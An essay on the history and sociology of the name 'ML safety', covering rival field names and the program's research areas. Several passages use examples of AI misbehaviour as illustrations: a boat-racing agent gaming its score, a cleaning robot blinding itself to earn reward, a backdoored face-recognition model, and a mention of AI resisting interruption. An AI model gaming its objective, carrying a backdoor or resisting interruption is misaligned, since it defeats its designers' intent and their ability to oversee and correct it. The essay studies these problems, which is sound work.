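# Why "ML Safety"? The Choice of a Name and the Search for Academic Standing

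## The ML safety program and the idea of boundary work

"ML safety" is a name for research on preventing harm from machine-learning systems. In September 2021 Dan Hendrycks, then a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, and three co-authors used it to name a research agenda. Over the next fifteen months Hendrycks and a growing number of colleagues set up a course, a summer school and a conference workshop under the same name.

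Much of what Hendrycks and his colleagues proposed to study was already called AI safety or alignment, and parts of it were called robustness. Hendrycks also went on to direct a nonprofit named the Center for AI Safety. The name "ML safety" was therefore a choice, and they don't seem to have explained it directly in print. They wrote a good deal about how to word safety research for other scientists, but that general advice is weaker evidence of their reasons than a direct explanation would be.

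### Terms, and how the field publishes

In ordinary software a programmer specifies each step, but in machine learning the programmer supplies examples, or a score to maximize, and a training procedure adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the system does well. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) stresses how little engineers can learn from these weights. They cannot read the system's logic from them, a short patch will not make the system error-free, and a large model may have skills its designers never planned. One of the paper's examples is OpenAI's language model GPT-3, whose larger versions could do arithmetic though nobody had explicitly taught them to.

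Nearly all of today's prominent AI systems come from machine learning, so "AI" and "ML" often cover the same products, but "artificial intelligence" is more closely associated with films about robots and predictions that machines will overtake people. A machine that could do so is called artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. Some researchers fear that AGI would bring an existential risk, or "x-risk", which is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, traces this fear to the early days of cybernetics and to a 1960 essay in which the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that as machines grew more capable, they might come to dominate people.

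AI safety, broadly, is any work on preventing harm from AI. Many people use the phrase more narrowly, for work on existential risk, and it is not always clear which sense a speaker means. Alignment means getting AI systems to pursue the goals they ought to pursue. Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a boat-racing game. The designers wanted a software agent to win the race, but the score they set it to maximize measured something else. The agent got a high score by going the wrong way, catching fire and ramming other boats, and it never finished the race. In the ML safety program, alignment is one of four research areas, along with robustness, monitoring and systemic safety.

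Machine-learning researchers publish quickly and mostly outside journals. A paper usually appears first as a preprint, which is posted online before any referee has approved it. *Insiders and Outsiders in Research on Machine Learning and Society* (Tao and Varshney, 2021) says that the preprint server arXiv hosts a large fraction of the field's papers. The authors then submit the paper to one of a few big annual conferences, such as NeurIPS (Neural Information Processing Systems) or ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations), where anonymous reviewers judge it, most of them machine-learning researchers. An accepted conference paper helps a researcher's career about as much as a journal article does in other sciences.

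The conferences also host workshops. *NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop 2022* explains to readers outside the field that these are independently run meetings on a research sub-area, with their own submissions and presentations. Workshops are generally easier to get into than the main conference, so new topics often appear there first.

### The program, its people and its money

- September 2021: the paper. The submission history of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) shows a first version on 28 September 2021 and a fifth on 16 June 2022. Hendrycks's co-authors were Nicholas Carlini of Google, John Schulman of OpenAI and Jacob Steinhardt of Berkeley. Hendrycks himself held two fellowships, one from the US National Science Foundation and one from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker with a program on risks from advanced AI.
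- By summer 2022: the Center for AI Safety. This is a nonprofit with Hendrycks at its head. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety* (2022) records a general grant of $5,160,000 in November of that year.
- Summer 2022: ML Safety Scholars. TW123, Dan H and colleagues (2022), in *Introducing the ML Safety Scholars Program*, a forum post under user names, offered undergraduates a paid nine-week course. It ran for ten weeks. Thomas Woodside, who managed it for the Center, reported more than 450 applications, just over 100 admissions, 41 dropouts and 63 graduates. The money came from a regranting program of the FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed that November.
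- August 2022: the course. On 6 August TW123, Dan H and Oliver Z (2022), in *Announcing the Introduction to ML Safety Course*, opened the teaching material to everyone. It was a project of the Center, with lectures by Hendrycks, for students who already knew machine learning. The Scholars had served as its test class.
- Late 2022: the workshop. NeurIPS's *Live Panel Discussion with the Invited Speakers* (2022) gives the official title as "Workshop on Machine Learning Safety". The organizers believed it was the first workshop at a leading machine-learning conference to discuss existential risk explicitly, and they offered prizes. Who paid for these is less certain. Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety* (2023) describes a grant of $1,433,000 to the Center that went partly to prizes for "safety-related competitions" at the same conference, and it does not name the workshop.

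Apart from the National Science Foundation, these funders had become interested in AI because it might cause catastrophes. Open Philanthropy filed its grants under potential risks from advanced AI. Its *Center for AI Safety Exit Grant October 2023* (2023), which records a last payment of $1,866,559, describes the Center's purpose as reducing existential risks from AI. With the November 2022 and February 2023 grants, the total is about $8.5 million, not counting further support in April 2023. These donors already knew they were funding work on such risks, so if the name "ML safety" was meant to win anyone over, it was a different audience.

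The students were not obviously that audience either. Woodside advertised the Scholars program on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two websites where existential risk from AI is an everyday topic. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to direct money and careers to wherever they do the most good.) The weekly readings included a long report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith on whether power-seeking AI is an existential risk. In Woodside's own account, which uses both names without comment, the students took a "Machine Learning Safety" program and many of them "noticeably accelerated their AI safety careers". Hendrycks also used both names. In the biographical note for his talk *ML Safety*, he introduced himself as director of the Center for AI Safety and in the next sentence as someone interested in ML safety. Any account of the name has to fit this pattern of using "AI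 safety" for the institution and "ML safety" for the research and teaching.

The phrase "ML safety" was in use before Hendrycks and his co-authors published their paper in 2021. *SafeML ICLR 2019*, a workshop held two years earlier, referred to "ML safety problems" and invited researchers in fairness, privacy and security as well as value alignment. About 100 people came, according to the Future of Life Institute's *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report* (2019). The use of the phrase as the name of an organized program was new in 2021.

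### Gieryn's boundary work

Sociologists use the concept of boundary work for cases where a label affects who counts as a proper scientist. Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, began by asking what sets science apart from other ways of producing knowledge, a question philosophers had argued over for more than a century. Karl Popper had proposed that a scientific theory must be refutable, and Robert Merton had pointed to the social norms of scientists. By 1983 many scholars had concluded that no such criterion worked, but Gieryn observed that people still drew the line every day. For example, schools teach chemistry but not alchemy, and the National Science Foundation funds some physicists but no psychics.

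So Gieryn instead studied how scientists draw the line. He defined boundary work as scientists attributing selected characteristics to science, such as its methods, values or organization of work, to build a social boundary that excludes some other activity as "non-science". Jobs, money and authority depend on where that boundary runs. Gieryn tied the practice to three goals, and each of his historical cases illustrates one of them well.

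Expansion is a profession's attempt to take over a domain that another profession holds. John Tyndall, a physicist and public lecturer in Victorian London, wanted more support for science and was competing with the Church and engineers for public esteem. He presented science as a matter of useful, observable fact when arguing against the clergy, but as pure theory when arguing against the engineers, who had built steam engines and telegraphs without much obvious help from physicists.

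Expulsion, which Gieryn called monopolization in 1983, protects the authority and resources of those who already have them by labeling rivals "pseudo" or "amateur". In early nineteenth-century Edinburgh, the anatomists did this to George Combe, the leading advocate of phrenology, whose adherents claimed to read character from bumps on the skull. Combe failed to get the university's chair of logic and could not form a phrenological section in the British Association for the Advancement of Science. Some phrenological ideas entered physiological psychology, but Combe remained an outsider.

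Protection of autonomy means keeping outsiders from controlling or blaming scientists. In 1982, when the Reagan administration wanted to restrict publication of research that might help the Soviet military, a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences replied that university research was basic science and contributed very little to such leaks. The panel also argued in the same report that American technology depended on this basic science, which therefore deserved better funding.

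Gieryn did not accuse any of these people of bad faith. He wrote that science really is both pure and applied, so the panel could truthfully describe it either way. Tensions within science allow several true descriptions, and professional interests guide the choice among them. He also expected to find the same style of argument between specialties within science, which is where ML safety would belong. Research on why neural networks fail is both machine-learning research and AI safety research, so the name could be accurate and still benefit somebody. In his later book *Cultural Boundaries of Science*, Gieryn examined disputes from phrenology to cold fusion and found no stable criteria that always separate science from the rest, so there is no neutral standard for deciding which name for a field is correct.

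Tao and Varshney, who apply the idea of boundary work to machine learning, add a distinction from later sociology between symbolic and social boundaries. A symbolic boundary is an agreement among members about what their field is and what it means to belong to it. A social boundary governs access to resources such as status, legitimacy and visibility. A new name can change the symbolic boundary at once, but one has to look at publications, jobs and grants to see whether the social boundary has moved too.

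### Shared words and plain descriptions

A boundary object, as distinct from boundary work, is a thing or a word that several groups use together while each understands it in its own way. Wang argues that "AI safety" is one. In the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, safety means limiting harms, including discrimination, that arise when a system runs as intended. In SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, it means preventing mass casualties and very large financial losses. A model could meet either document's standard and fail the other's, but the shared term lets officials, companies and researchers work together.

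Boundary work divides people into insiders and outsiders, while a boundary object lets them cooperate without settling who belongs in which group. The name "ML safety" might do some of both. A specialist in image classifiers who has never thought about AGI and someone who expects AGI to end badly could both use the name for their papers, without either having to persuade the other.

Or the name might just describe the work. "Marine biology" describes what a department studies, and nobody's standing would change much if the department preferred "ocean biology". One can check fairly directly whether "ML safety" is descriptive in the same way, by seeing whether everything under the heading involves machine learning and whether the organizers leave out safety work that does not.

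### An example from nanotechnology

The engineer Eric Drexler made the word "nanotechnology" famous with a book in 1986. He used it to mean molecular assemblers, hypothetical machines that would build almost anything by placing molecules one at a time, and he warned that assemblers able to copy themselves might run out of control. By 2000, chemists and materials scientists were using the word for more modest work, the study of very small particles, tubes and films, and the US government was starting a large funding program, the National Nanotechnology Initiative. Richard Smalley, a chemist with a Nobel Prize, argued in 2001, and again in a published exchange with Drexler in 2003, that assemblers could not work. He said their "fingers" would be too fat and too sticky to handle single atoms. Drexler answered that his designs had no such fingers, and that enzymes already position molecules precisely.

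That was a real disagreement about chemistry, but it was also a contest over who could speak for nanotechnology. It let chemists and materials scientists keep the word and the federal money that came with it, while shedding its association with runaway machines. It also gave officials a program that was easier to defend. Drexler lost the word he had popularized and began calling his own subject "molecular manufacturing".

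Tao and Varshney summarize a broader study of nanotechnology by the sociologist Stine Grodal. In her account, the core groups, who had entered the field early, first widened its definition and brought in new members. Entrepreneurs, service providers and university scientists claimed membership once there were resources to share. The core groups then felt that their identity and resources were under threat, so they narrowed the definition and policed who belonged, and some newcomers left for other fields. Drexler's case fits this pattern only in part, since he entered the field early and still ended up outside it.

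The comparison with ML safety is also limited because Smalley and his allies drew a line that excluded Drexler, whereas Hendrycks and his colleagues were choosing a name for themselves. If theirs was boundary work, it looks most like expansion, an effort to broaden what counts as ordinary machine-learning research to include safety. The end of their paper supports this reading. They wrote that people ask for bridges, not "safe bridges", because engineers consider safety part of the job.

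### Three explanations of the name

More than one of the following explanations can be true, so the useful evidence for each is what would be surprising if that explanation were false.

The organizers may have wanted to avoid the stigma of existential-risk talk, because "AI safety" made many scientists think of AGI and extinction. If so, one would expect them to advise sympathetic readers to keep such talk away from other researchers, and to discuss existential risk noticeably less in texts for machine-learning audiences than in forum posts. Open discussion of extinction under the ML safety name counts against this explanation, and the 2022 workshop is one example.

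The organizers may have wanted a name that suited conferences and their reviewers, who reward work that looks like machine learning. This motive differs from avoiding stigma, because a reviewer with no objection to existential risk as a topic may still reject a paper that has no experiments. If so, the documents should be full of benchmarks, measurable progress and publishable problems, with advice about getting papers accepted. The name should also matter most in settings where peer review is important.

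The organizers may instead have wanted to mark a real difference in research content, because their agenda included more than alignment and left out safety work that did not use machine learning. If so, we would expect them to define the field so that it includes some projects and excludes others, keep to that definition when it is inconvenient, and use the name as carefully with colleagues as with outsiders. Woodside's free switching between "ML safety" and "AI safety" is weak evidence against the last of these.

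## The names already in use and what each had come to mean

Hendrycks and his co-authors had at least half a dozen names to choose from in 2021. People had coined some of them to replace an earlier name that gave the wrong impression, so renaming was already fairly common in the field.

### Friendly AI and alignment

The oldest name is "Friendly AI". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher, began using it around 2001 for a superintelligence (an AI far beyond human ability at nearly everything) that would be benevolent toward people. It was the standard term at the nonprofit he helped found, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), but university computer scientists rarely used it. MIRI's staff eventually grew unhappy with the name and wanted a more neutral one. They meant it to cover the whole technical problem of making a very powerful AI safe, but "friendly" suggested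 that the only difficulty was giving the machine kind intentions.

Some researchers settled on "alignment". In November 2014 Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the standard AI textbook, wrote of a "value alignment problem", meaning the problem of matching an AI system's objective to human values. MIRI took up the word at about the same time. Paul Christiano, a researcher at OpenAI who had been writing about "AI control", switched to "alignment" in 2017 at MIRI's suggestion. A newsletter and an online forum with the word in their titles appeared in 2018.

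These people did not all mean the same thing by "alignment." For Christiano, an aligned AI is one that tries to do what its operators want. Yudkowsky used the word for all the research needed to get good outcomes from very advanced AI. If engineers knew that an AI wanted to harm them and worked out how to keep it from succeeding, they would be doing alignment research in Yudkowsky's sense but not in Christiano's.

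At first, most machine-learning researchers ignored the word "alignment" in either sense. David Krueger (2026), in *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, recalls that many of them doubted the problem was real or thought it silly to talk about an AI system's goals. He dates the change to GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. GPT-3 could translate a word if the user first typed a few translated words for it to continue, but it did not follow plain instructions. Alignment researchers had been warning about roughly this problem, a system that has an ability but does not do what people want. Other researchers then began to use "alignment" to mean getting language models to follow instructions. This shift was still under way in September 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, and the people who used the word were still mainly those worried about existential risk.

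### Accidents in *Concrete Problems*

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) did more than any other paper to make "AI safety" a topic in machine learning. Its six authors worked at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. Two of them, Jacob Steinhardt and John Schulman, wrote *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* with Hendrycks five years later.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" defined its subject as accidents in machine-learning systems. An accident happens when a designer has a task in mind, perhaps only informally, and the system built for it produces harmful and unexpected results. The paper sorted accidents by where in the process things went wrong, using an imaginary office-cleaning robot as the example.

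- The designer may write down the wrong objective. A robot that earns reward only for cleaning may knock over a vase because that is quicker, which is a negative side effect. If it earns reward for seeing no mess, it may switch off its own vision, which is reward hacking.
- The designer may know the right objective but find it too expensive to check often. The robot should throw away candy wrappers and keep stray phones, but it cannot ask the staff about every object. The authors called this problem scalable oversight.
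- The objective may be right and the learning may still go wrong. A robot should experiment with mopping strategies but never put a wet mop in an electrical outlet (safe exploration). Habits it learned in an office may also be dangerous on a factory floor (distributional shift).

This definition does not depend on how intelligent the system is. The broken vase counts as an accident, and so would the destruction of humanity by a superintelligence pursuing a badly written objective. Amodei and colleagues acknowledged that much of the public discussion concerned superintelligent agents, but they thought accidents could be discussed productively without such scenarios, which tended to produce "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision". They listed MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute under the heading "Futurist Community" and described MIRI's work as more philosophical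 than their own, which they called an empirical study of practical problems.

Drawing that line was close to what Gieryn called boundary work, but the authors did not disown the other group's concerns. They noted that MIRI had already studied some of the same issues, and they expected their own research to help against both short-term and long-term risks.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) is a useful precedent for "ML safety" because it presented the subject as ordinary machine learning without changing its name. The body of the paper is almost entirely about machine learning and accidents, and it mentions "AI safety" as what people often called the subject in public discussions. Two of the paper's authors later co-wrote "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety".

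The word "accident" leaves out intentional harm. Amodei and colleagues supported research on privacy, fairness, security and the abuse of AI but treated these as separate problems. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) took three of the original paper's problems, matched each to a real case, and looked for aspects of the case that a focus on the technical design process would miss. Hendrycks and colleagues included attackers and malicious users from the start, so "accident" would have been too narrow a word for their subject.

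Some people in the effective altruism movement liked the word for another reason. About a year after the paper appeared, someone proposed saying "AI accidents" instead of "AI risk", because a skeptic who scoffed at extinction could still agree that self-driving cars should not crash. The two sides would then disagree only about how large an accident could get. One objection was that if a researcher agreed to prevent car crashes, others might count this as support for a much more specific theory about AGI.

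### Reliable and robust machine learning

Researchers who wanted to avoid the subject of AGI could talk about "reliable" or "robust" machine learning. *CfP* (Steinhardt, 2016), a call for papers, announced a workshop called "Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild" at ICML, one of the large machine-learning conferences. The organizers asked how anyone could be confident that a system that had worked well in the past would continue to do so when its inputs changed or an adversary tampered with them. The workshop's three topics were robustness, adaptation and monitoring. Robustness and monitoring were also the names of two of the four areas of ML safety in 2021.

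The call did not mention AGI or extinction, but two of the six organizers, Andrew Critch and Jessica Taylor, worked at MIRI. The others came from universities and included Tom Dietterich of Oregon State, a senior figure in machine learning. The workshop ran again that December at NIPS (now NeurIPS) and in 2017 at ICML, with Steinhardt again listed as an organizer (ICML, 2017).

Two descriptions of the December edition survive, each written for a different audience. The organizers wrote in the conference abstract, NIPS's *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild*, that they wanted to strengthen "the field of reliability engineering for machine learning systems", and gave self-driving cars and surgical assistants as examples. One of the sponsors, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, told its own readers in CSER's *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild* that the workshop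 had featured 29 papers "in AI safety". It added that such workshops "embed safety in the wider field" and give researchers somewhere to publish. Both descriptions could be accurate, since a paper on detecting unfamiliar inputs is reliability engineering and may also help with AI safety. But the center plainly saw the workshop as a way to bring safety into the mainstream, and nothing in the abstract suggested this to attendees. A researcher who later co-wrote the ML safety program had therefore helped run such events under a technical name five years before it appeared.

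"Robust" was even more technical. At ICML in 2019, a workshop on uncertainty and robustness in deep learning covered anomaly detection, corrupted images and calibration, or making a model's stated confidence match how often it is right. ICML's page for the workshop lists Hendrycks, then a doctoral student, as an invited speaker. Most of his research at the time fitted under this heading.

### Krueger's account of "AI safety"

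Krueger wrote in 2026 that people concerned about existential risk adopted the name "AI safety" around 2015. He sees this as an effort to make their subject legitimate by broadening it to include problems such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing, and he gave *Concrete Problems* as an example. In his view this partly worked, but it left the original group without a name of its own, and some of its members later promoted "existential safety" to undo the dilution.

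If Krueger is right, "ML safety" looks like the field's second attempt at the same thing. He was close to these events. Amodei and colleagues thanked him for detailed feedback on their draft, and he later co-wrote the main document on existential safety. But he was looking back over more than ten years and presented the motive as his own interpretation, so his account is worth comparing with what people wrote at the time.

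The best-known document from 2015 is an open letter titled "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence". Amodei and colleagues put the number of signatures at 8,600 and quote its call to study how to reap AI's benefits "while avoiding the potential pitfalls". Those pitfalls could include anything from a car crash to the end of humanity, a breadth that fits Krueger's account. The title used "robust and beneficial" rather than "AI safety", so the effort to broaden the subject did not depend on the latter name. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy had already published on "artificial intelligence safety engineering" by 2013, so it is more accurate to say that "AI safety" came into wide use around 2015 than that anyone introduced it then.

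*Concrete Problems* fits the account better, because it deliberately broadened the subject. But the reason it gives is that discussion of extreme scenarios lacked precision, which is a claim about how to do good research. Someone could hold that view and also want a respectable image, and the paper gives no way to tell the two motives apart. CSER's remark about embedding safety in the wider field is more direct evidence of a strategy, although it concerns a workshop with "reliable" in its name.

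By the end of the decade, the broad meaning of "AI safety" had taken hold, and engineers who had never worried about extinction had as good a claim to the name as anyone else. SafeAI, a workshop on "Artificial Intelligence Safety" held in Honolulu in January 2019, aimed to consider AI and safety engineering together and to gather experience from industry. The program in CSER's *SafeAI 2019* included talks on requirements assurance and robot motion planning alongside a paper co-written by two of the center's researchers.

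### AGI safety and existential safety

People who wanted to be more exact could name the kind of system they feared, as in "AGI safety", or the size of the harm, as in "existential safety".

"AGI safety" was in use by the mid-2010s, mostly among a small number of researchers at AI companies, nonprofits and a few universities. The name made the subject clear, but a reader who thought AGI impossible or centuries away could dismiss the research because of it. Critch and Krueger (2020) argued in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* that AI systems could conceivably cause human extinction without ever reaching human-level intelligence or fully general reasoning. If so, the name "AGI safety" leaves out part of the danger.

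Their own term was "existential safety". They knew of no technical research agenda that discussed existential risk from AI explicitly and at length, and they offered several possible reasons. One was that the public had come to know the idea as a science-fiction trope, which put some academics off. Another was that most research relevant to existential safety also applies to smaller problems, so authors tend to explain their work in terms of those problems.

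They went on to set out how existential safety relates to ordinary safety:

- Present-day AI systems were too limited to pose existential risks.
- Present-day systems did have safety problems, and solutions to these might carry over to more powerful ones. A method that failed to carry over could be worse than useless, because it would "yield a false sense of security".
- Problems that most people do not class as safety at all, such as fairness and accountability, could become matters of existential safety once AI had enough influence on the world.

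This supports part of Krueger's later account. By 2020 he and Critch did think that "safety" alone was too vague, and they drew the distinction with some care. But they welcomed the overlap with smaller problems, calling it "a feature, not a bug" because it could lead to useful collaborations. The complaint that a broad "AI safety" had absorbed the original concern is much clearer in what Krueger wrote in 2026 than in the 2020 document.

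Others also used "existential safety." *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) is a history of the subject under that name, which it defines as preventing AI from posing risks at least as morally significant as human extinction. In 2021, though, it was still a specialist's term, and about the worst available choice for interesting a skeptical conference reviewer.

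### "Machine learning safety" before 2021

The name predates the SafeML workshop of 2019. Kush Varshney, a researcher at IBM, was writing about machine-learning safety by January 2016, five months before *Concrete Problems*. In *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, Varshney (2016) started from how engineers understand safety in bridges, toys and chemical plants, and asked what that idea would mean for a learning algorithm.

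Machine learning normally works by minimizing risk, which in this technical sense means expected error. If h is the model, X the input, Y the correct answer and L a measure of how far off a prediction is, the risk is R(h) = E[L(h(X), Y)]. The designer does not know the true distribution of X and Y, so in practice the algorithm minimizes the average error on a set of training examples. Varshney argued that this is not enough for safety, for two reasons. First, L measures error without regard to whether a mistake kills someone or only shows them a dull news story. Second, an average is informative only about conditions like those in the training data, and harm often comes from rare or unexpected conditions whose probabilities nobody knows. Varshney called this second problem epistemic uncertainty, and he defined safety as reducing both the risk and the uncertainty of harmful events.

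One of his proposed remedies changes what the designer minimizes. Let θ stand for whatever the designer does not know about the conditions of use, and let R*(θ) be the lowest risk any model could achieve if θ were known. The designer can then choose the model h that minimizes the largest value of R(h, θ) − R*(θ) over all θ. This guards against very bad performance in the worst case instead of aiming for good performance on average, much as engineers build a bridge to carry more than its expected load.

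Varshney took no position on AGI. He wrote that machine-learning systems needed to be engineered for safety whether they were simply tools, would soon surpass human intelligence, or were something in between. He also said he hoped to set an agenda for further "machine learning safety research". That October, in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016) offered what they believed was the first precise definition of safety for machine learning in general. Their examples ranged from surgical robots to prison parole.

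Safety engineers also took up the phrase. Faria (2018), in *Machine Learning Safety*, surveyed the subject for a symposium on safety-critical systems in York. Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues (2019), in *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles*, applied it to self-driving cars, where existing software standards did not deal well with models that nobody can read or fully verify. Mohseni, Yu and colleagues (2021), a group from NVIDIA and the University of Texas, surveyed some 300 papers in *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety*. They posted the first version in June 2021, three months before the paper by Hendrycks and colleagues. Their aim was to make models dependable outside the laboratory, and they did not mention rogue AI when setting it out. In a later version they listed the Hendrycks paper among related surveys, evidently regarding it as work on the same subject.

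The SafeML workshop at ICLR in 2019 came closest to what Hendrycks and his colleagues would later do. According to Viktoriya Krakovna, one of its organizers, a main goal was to bring together researchers on near-term and long-term safety. In ICLR's official abstract, *Safe Machine Learning*, the organizers added that they hoped to make attendees more aware of the impact of their research. They grouped safety problems under specification, robustness and assurance, which put fairness and privacy alongside reward hacking and the question of whether an AI might resist interruption.

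In a report for the Future of Life Institute, Krakovna counted 35 accepted papers. Only 5 dealt with long-term safety or value alignment, while 14 dealt with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a model. An umbrella name could attract a respectable number of machine-learning researchers, but most of them brought the research they were already doing. Panelists also cautioned that solutions to near-term problems might not work for long-term ones, the same worry Critch and Krueger raised a year later.

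Three of the 2021 paper's four authors had some part in SafeML. The workshop accepted a paper by Hendrycks and two colleagues on how pre-training can make models more robust, and another that Nicholas Carlini co-wrote on adversarial robustness. Carlini, Steinhardt and Varshney are in what seems to be the list of reviewers on the SafeML ICLR 2019 website. Schulman is not listed as a reviewer or as an author of an accepted paper, though he had co-written *Concrete Problems*. Hendrycks and his co-authors therefore very likely knew the phrase "ML safety" before they used it.

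Hendrycks and colleagues did not claim to have invented the name "ML Safety". Their abstract promised "a new roadmap for ML Safety" and referred to problems that "the field needs to address", which is how people write about a field that already exists. They added an organized program and, unlike the safety engineers, emphasized "long-term and long-tail risks". They arguably took over the name rather than made it up. It already had a technical meaning that nobody associated with extinction, and they gave it a wider one.

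### When researchers avoided "artificial intelligence"

Leaving out the letters "AI" has an older precedent. The field has gone through "AI winters", periods of disappointment when interest and funding collapsed. The British government cut support for most university AI research after a damning 1973 report by the mathematician James Lighthill. Funding fell again in the late 1980s, when the market for expert systems, programs built on hand-written rules, fell short of expectations.

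Afterwards some computer scientists and engineers avoided the term "artificial intelligence" for fear that others would take them for wild-eyed dreamers, the journalist John Markoff reported in the *New York Times* in 2005. They wrote about informatics, knowledge-based systems, computational intelligence or machine learning instead. The phrase "machine learning" dates from the 1950s and describes a particular method, so it wasn't just a euphemism, but it had the advantage of raising lower expectations.

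Computer scientists had changed their vocabulary to protect their standing before, and "machine learning" was one of the terms they had turned to. But circumstances were different in 2021. Critch and Krueger had noted in 2020 that AI was enjoying high activity and abundant funding, and that a winter some had predicted for the 2010s did not seem to have happened. Companies were by then eager to attach "artificial intelligence" to their products. If Hendrycks and his colleagues had a reason to avoid "AI", it would have to be something about the phrase "AI safety" in particular, since the old concern that the field had promised too much and delivered too little hardly applied.

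### The names compared

As of 2021 the names differed roughly as follows.

| Name | Implies AGI? | Implies existential risk? | Main users in 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly AI | Yes | Usually | MIRI and its readers, though it was falling out of use |
| AI safety | No, but many people assumed it | Depends on the speaker | Existential-risk researchers, with a growing number of engineers |
| Alignment | Often | Usually | Existential-risk researchers and some AI companies |
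| AGI safety | Yes | Usually | A small group at companies, nonprofits and universities |
| Existential safety | No | Yes | Critch, Krueger and a few others |
| Reliable or robust ML | No | No | Machine-learning researchers |
| ML safety | No | No | Safety engineers and some workshop organizers |

The entries for "AI safety" and "alignment" are the most debatable, because the use of both terms was changing. Krueger wrote in his 2021 doctoral thesis that "AI safety" had until recently been the usual term for technical work on existential risk, but that "AI alignment" had become more popular and was more specific to that concern.

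On these three points, "reliable" or "robust" machine learning would have served Hendrycks and his colleagues as well as "ML safety". Machine-learning researchers already accepted both names, Steinhardt had organized workshops under one, and Hendrycks had built his early reputation under the other. They would not have needed the word "safety" if they had only wanted to sound like ordinary machine learning. But "robust" covers only one of their four areas, and neither word readily suggests a danger to society. An explanation of the name therefore has to account for why they kept "safety", as well as for the word they dropped.

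## What ML safety covers and how it differs from alignment

In the 2021 paper, Hendrycks and his co-authors sorted twelve research problems into four areas: robustness, monitoring, alignment and "external safety", which they later renamed systemic safety. Any difference between ML safety and research that already had a name should appear in this list. Hendrycks kept the same four areas and the same general name when he summarized the paper in May 2023.

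### A problem from each area

Robustness researchers try to make models withstand unusual events and deliberate attacks. The best-known problem in this area is adversarial examples, which are slightly altered inputs that fool a model. In a 2022 forum post, *Open Problems in AI X-Risk*, Hendrycks and a co-author wrote that no model was yet as robust as a person, even on MNIST, a simple dataset of handwritten digits.

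Researchers who work on monitoring try to spot hazards, including ones hidden inside a model. Suppose a face-recognition system controls a building's door, and someone has tampered with its training data so that anyone wearing a certain pair of glasses gets in. The system passes every ordinary test. Researchers want tools that can find such a "backdoor" before anyone uses it.

Alignment research, as the program defines it, deals with models that pursue the wrong goals. The boat that piled up points instead of finishing its race is an example of proxy gaming, in which a system exploits flaws in a measure that stands in for what its designers want. One suggested remedy was to have a model learn a better measure of what people value. But an agent that maximizes this measure will tend to exploit any errors in it, so the measure also has to be robust.

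Systemic safety is about the setting in which people build and use AI. For example, even a carefully trained model runs on ordinary computers with security holes, so the program included research on using machine learning to detect intruders and repair faulty code.

### The risk formula and a road scene

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, connected the four areas with a formula from general risk analysis, which the ML Safety course also taught:

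Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

A hazard is a source of danger. Exposure is the extent to which people, property or systems are subject to the hazard, and vulnerability is how easily the hazard damages them. The multiplication sign only means that the three factors interact, and the formula isn't meant for numerical calculation. A chemical company, for example, can reduce risk by using less dangerous chemicals (less hazard), building its plant far from towns (less exposure) or giving its workers protective clothing (less vulnerability).

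In this scheme, robustness reduces vulnerability, monitoring reduces exposure, and alignment reduces the hazards that come from the model itself. Systemic safety can reduce any of these three factors when the danger comes from the wider setting.

*Unsolved ML safety problems* (Hendrycks, 2021) shows several road scenes that a self-driving car might never have met in training, such as birds on the road, a pedestrian's reflection, and an ambulance in front of a green light. If a green light meant a clear road in all the car's training images, the ambulance in its path would be a hazard.

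Robustness researchers would try to make the car less vulnerable, perhaps by training its vision system on rare and distorted scenes until it brakes for an obstacle whatever the color of the light.

Researchers in monitoring would add an anomaly detector, a program that scores how much a scene differs from the training data. Above a certain score, the car slows down and hands control to a person. This reduces exposure because the car no longer relies on its vision system in that situation, although the system is no better at recognizing the ambulance.

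Alignment would not help against this hazard, because the ambulance is outside the model. Alignment would matter if the developers had rewarded the car only for short journeys and the car had learned to squeeze past emergency vehicles. The car's own goal would then be the hazard, and the developers would need to give the car a better one.

Systemic safety would matter if a hacker could get into the car's ordinary software and switch off the anomaly detector. A tool that found and patched the security hole would make the car safer without changing how it drives.

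### How the definitions changed

In his October 2021 summary, Hendrycks described alignment as "steering ML systems". By the fifth version of the paper, in June 2022, the description had changed to "reducing inherent model hazards", and external safety had been renamed systemic safety.

"Steering" suggests a person directing a machine toward a goal, which is close to Christiano's sense of alignment. "Inherent hazard" is an industrial safety term for a danger characteristic of a system, like the dangerous materials in a chemical plant. In their course announcement, TW123 and colleagues acknowledged that people define alignment in various ways and explained that the hazards they meant come from models pursuing the wrong goals. The subject had therefore hardly changed, but the new wording made alignment one source of danger among several. Yudkowsky, by contrast, used "alignment" to mean all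 the research needed for a good outcome.

The word "external" had been a little awkward, because a company's careless attitude to safety is external to its model but not to the company. Hendrycks and Mazeika used the term "systemic hazard", which covers this case better because it refers to dangers from the broader social and technical system, including management and safety culture.

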